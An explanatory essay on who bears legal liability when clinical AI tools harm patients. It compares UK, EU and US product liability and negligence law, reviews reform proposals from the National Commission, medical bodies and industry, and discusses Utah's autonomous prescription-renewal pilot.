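A hospital that has compensated a patient can try to recover some of the money from the developer. Clyde & Co describe two ways to do this in English law. The hospital can rely on a contract in which the developer agreed to indemnify it, or it can claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Under the Act, a court divides the cost according to what is just, considering each party's responsibility for the damage. But the hospital can use the Act only if the developer is also liable to the patient, and otherwise has to rely on the contract.

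The terms of a hospital's contract with a developer can matter more than any theory of shared responsibility. Suppose a patient receives £400,000 in compensation and a valid clause limits the developer's total liability to the hospital to £100,000. The hospital bears at least £300,000 even if the developer caused all the harm. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree on a clear way to recover money from them. A large trust may be able to negotiate such terms, but a GP practice that accepts an ambient scribe's standard terms online probably cannot.

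### What developers answer for

A patient can sue a developer for negligence, but has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that developers of task-specific tools may often owe such a duty. Companies that build general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability when harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that others tested inadequately. A patient would therefore have a stronger claim against the maker of an X-ray tool than against the maker of a chatbot that a doctor consults about an X-ray.

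Product liability claims are usually easier for patients because they do not require proof of negligence. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. Clyde & Co suggest that the Act might cover X-ray equipment containing AI but not a chatbot. A company could therefore be strictly liable for image-reading software it sells inside a scanner, but not for the same software when a hospital downloads it.

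The EU has removed this distinction. Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts software as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

| | UK: Consumer Protection Act 1987 | EU: Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | Probably not a product | A product, even when supplied through the cloud |
| AI built into a machine | Covered | Covered |
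| Proof | The patient proves the defect, the damage and the causal link | The same, but courts can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove |
| Developer's evidence | Ordinary court rules on disclosure | Courts can order disclosure once the patient's claim is plausible |
| Faults that arise after sale | The producer has a defence if the defect did not exist at the time of supply | No such defence for updates within the developer's control |
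| Final deadline | 10 years after supply | 10 years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear |

The directive also prevents a developer from reducing its liability to the patient on the grounds that someone else contributed to the harm. If a developer's defective tool missed a tumour, the developer could not pay the patient less because the radiologist missed it too, though it might later recover part of the money from the hospital. A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a tool outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it on the hospital's own scans.

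Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules still apply to tools already on the market, so the directive will not cover most of the software that European hospitals use this winter unless the developer substantially modifies it. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) attributes the contrast with English law to different regulatory philosophies. The EU has also been selective, dropping its own proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

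In the US, patients can bring product liability claims under state law, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. If a device has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, federal law blocks most such claims. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, so their manufacturers do not have this protection. In many states, the manufacturer of a medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician rather than the patient. A developer could therefore try to shift blame to the physician by telling users to verify every output, even if they have little time to do it.

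#### Whether a missed tumour is a defect

Even where software counts as a product, a wrong output does not prove that the software is defective. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. A developer that advertised 90% sensitivity could argue that its tool works as described when it misses one tumour in ten.

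English judges have taken different approaches to products that sometimes fail. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), patients infected with hepatitis C through transfusions won their case even though doctors knew that some blood carried an unavoidable risk. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood. In Gee v DePuy (2018), which concerned metal hip implants, the judge held that an implant is not defective simply because it fails, since every hip implant can fail. A diagnostic tool with published error rates seems closer to the hip implant.

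The patient has a better argument if the tool performs worse than the developer promised, but causation is hard to prove. Suppose the tool finds 85% of tumours instead of the promised 90%. Among 100 patients with a tumour, it misses 15 instead of 10. A patient whose tumour it missed therefore has only a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the shortfall, which is not enough to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. That chance would exceed half only if the tool missed more than 20 of the 100 tumours. The patient would not need these averages if an expert could show that a properly working version flags the patient's own film.

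#### Bias that a clinician cannot see

Some errors appear only across many patients, so a clinician looking at one patient's result can hardly be expected to notice them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs rather than by illness. Because the healthcare system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

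California's SB 503, the new law on developers' documentation, also addresses bias in clinical AI. The 2025 draft of the bill asked developers and the organisations using their tools to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with a foreseeable risk of biased outputs and to reduce that risk. Dividing the work this way makes sense because only the developer knows how it trained the tool, and only the hospital knows which patients it uses the tool on. Documentation helps only if someone at the hospital uses it to check the tool's results for different groups of patients.

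### Proposals for reform

Many people who work with clinical AI think the present law is inadequate. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group set up by the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, received 761 responses to its call for evidence. Browne Jacobson report that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the professions or the public as a whole, but even groups with opposing interests largely agreed.

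#### Making software a product

In its report *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors against claims, calls for legislation that clearly classifies AI systems as products (*“Widening gulf” between AI and the law*, June 2026). The organisation argues that without this change, developers are likely to escape strict liability, so patients will sue the NHS or private clinicians even when the fault is in the software.

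Medical Protection has a financial interest in this change because it would help move the cost of claims from its members to developers. It also introduced an underwriting position on AI in December 2025. But its main argument is sound, since it is hard to justify different rules for the same software depending on whether a company sells it inside a machine. The change would help less than its supporters may hope, because a tool that missed tumours at the advertised rate would not become defective, and a careless clinician would not be protected.

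Developers could reply that strict liability would raise prices and drive out small companies, which may be unable to insure themselves against a fault repeated in 200 hospitals. Patients might then lose tools that would have found their cancers. That would be a real harm, but without strict liability an injured patient or the NHS bears the loss, and neither can fix the software. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, including how it applies to AI, and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026.

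#### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission published a report with 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Medical Protection welcomed the report's recognition that clinicians may become a liability sink and its view that they should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. Medical Protection was disappointed that the report did not specifically recommend updating product liability law.

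The Commission instead recommends clearer arrangements between the existing parties. Under Recommendation 28, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including who delivers the required risk controls. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's hope that this will stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Under Recommendation 33, providers should train their staff to use AI. The Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring the relevant organisations together so that patients can get redress when their care falls below what they could reasonably expect.

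These recommendations are useful but leave two problems. A contract between the developer and the hospital binds only them, so a radiologist may be unable to enforce a promise of training or time for checks. Redress for substandard care also does not help a patient when the tool was wrong but everyone provided reasonable care.

The government accepted all the recommendations, as the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) announced on 6 October, but this did not change the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA will set up a working group on who is responsible for what, whose members will include NHS Resolution, the Care Quality Commission and the professional regulators. The MHRA has promised a detailed implementation plan by spring 2027. Until then, clinicians who want to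 know their hospital's share of responsibility will have to read its policies and ask about its contracts.

#### What developers and patients want

techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* presents the view of the technology industry. Its members told the MHRA that unclear liability creates a climate of fear for developers as well as for the organisations that use their tools. The trade body supports the Commission's principle that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. Developers have good reason to like this principle, because it protects them too. A developer cannot control a hospital that uses an adult X-ray tool on children, and a company that supplies a general-purpose model may not even know that a hospital is using it.

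Patients seem to care less about how the organisations divide the cost than about whether somebody checks the tool and answers for mistakes. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops for the Commission with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. They put accuracy first and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. These wishes conflict when a person checking an accurate tool makes its results worse. Patients also want every output verified, which would be expensive if it included the thousands of "clear" films a hospital produces.

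A more radical alternative is New Zealand's public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. In return, patients generally cannot sue for compensation, though they can still complain about the doctor separately. They also have to show that treatment, or a failure to treat, caused an injury that meets the scheme's conditions, so a missed tumour would not qualify automatically. However, a developer that doesn't have to pay for its errors has less financial reason to prevent them.

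#### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association's frameworks of October 2026 tie accountability to authority, control and knowledge. In the case of the overnight update, this principle would move most of the blame from the radiologist to the developer. It is harder to apply when different people have the authority, the control and the knowledge. For example, the developer may know about a fault but not control how the hospital uses the tool, while the radiologist may have authority over the report but not know about the fault. Someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each factor.

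The association's November policy goes further by seeking legal protection for doctors who decline AI advice. Such a law could counter the pressure on doctors to agree with a tool for legal safety. But in the earlier example of a 92% accurate tool and an 80% accurate clinician, the tool is right in about three-quarters of their disagreements. A law that protected every refusal would protect many wrong ones, and some patients injured as a result could lose their compensation. Protecting only reasonable refusals would be fairer, but it would add little to the existing defence that the physician met the standard of care.

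Medical associations and defence bodies represent clinicians, so their proposals unsurprisingly move liability elsewhere. A more even-handed approach would protect clinicians for reasoned reliance on an approved tool as well as for reasoned refusal, and would make the hospital or developer compensate the patient in both cases.

### When no clinician reviews the decision

All these arrangements are meant for cases in which a clinician makes the final decision, but Utah's pilot of prescription renewals was designed to let an AI make it. The state agreed to relax some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use its AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. When the pilot began in January 2026, it covered about 190 common drugs and excluded others, such as those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Physicians were to review the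 first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions by itself.

Those reviews give only limited assurance. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A rare but dangerous mistake, such as renewing a drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, might not appear among the first 250. The reviewing physicians can answer for the renewals they approved, but not for the thousands that follow.

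The company is the obvious party to pay compensation, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system. An earlier precedent is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. Its maker accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and must accept it. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce reached a compatible conclusion about English law, that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

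Insurance does not replace the other kinds of accountability. An AI system has no licence for a medical board to suspend, and Utah's Medical Licensing Board could only call for the pilot's suspension. The state office behind the pilot can end its agreement with the company, but ending a whole programme is a poor substitute for an inquiry into one patient's prescription. The FSMB's workgroup on autonomous AI will have to consider who should face that inquiry. One option is to require each system to have a named, licensed medical director who would answer for its limits, its monitoring and the decision to keep it running. This would be fair only if the director could see the system's errors and switch it off, since otherwise the company would be hiring the director as a liability sink.

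An English patient harmed by a similar system could first claim against the NHS organisation that used it, relying on its non-delegable duty. If nobody had been negligent, that claim could fail, and a product liability claim over standalone software probably would too. Freshfields quote the Legal Statement as saying that, without fault and outside the narrow scope of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here would mean that the patient bears the loss.
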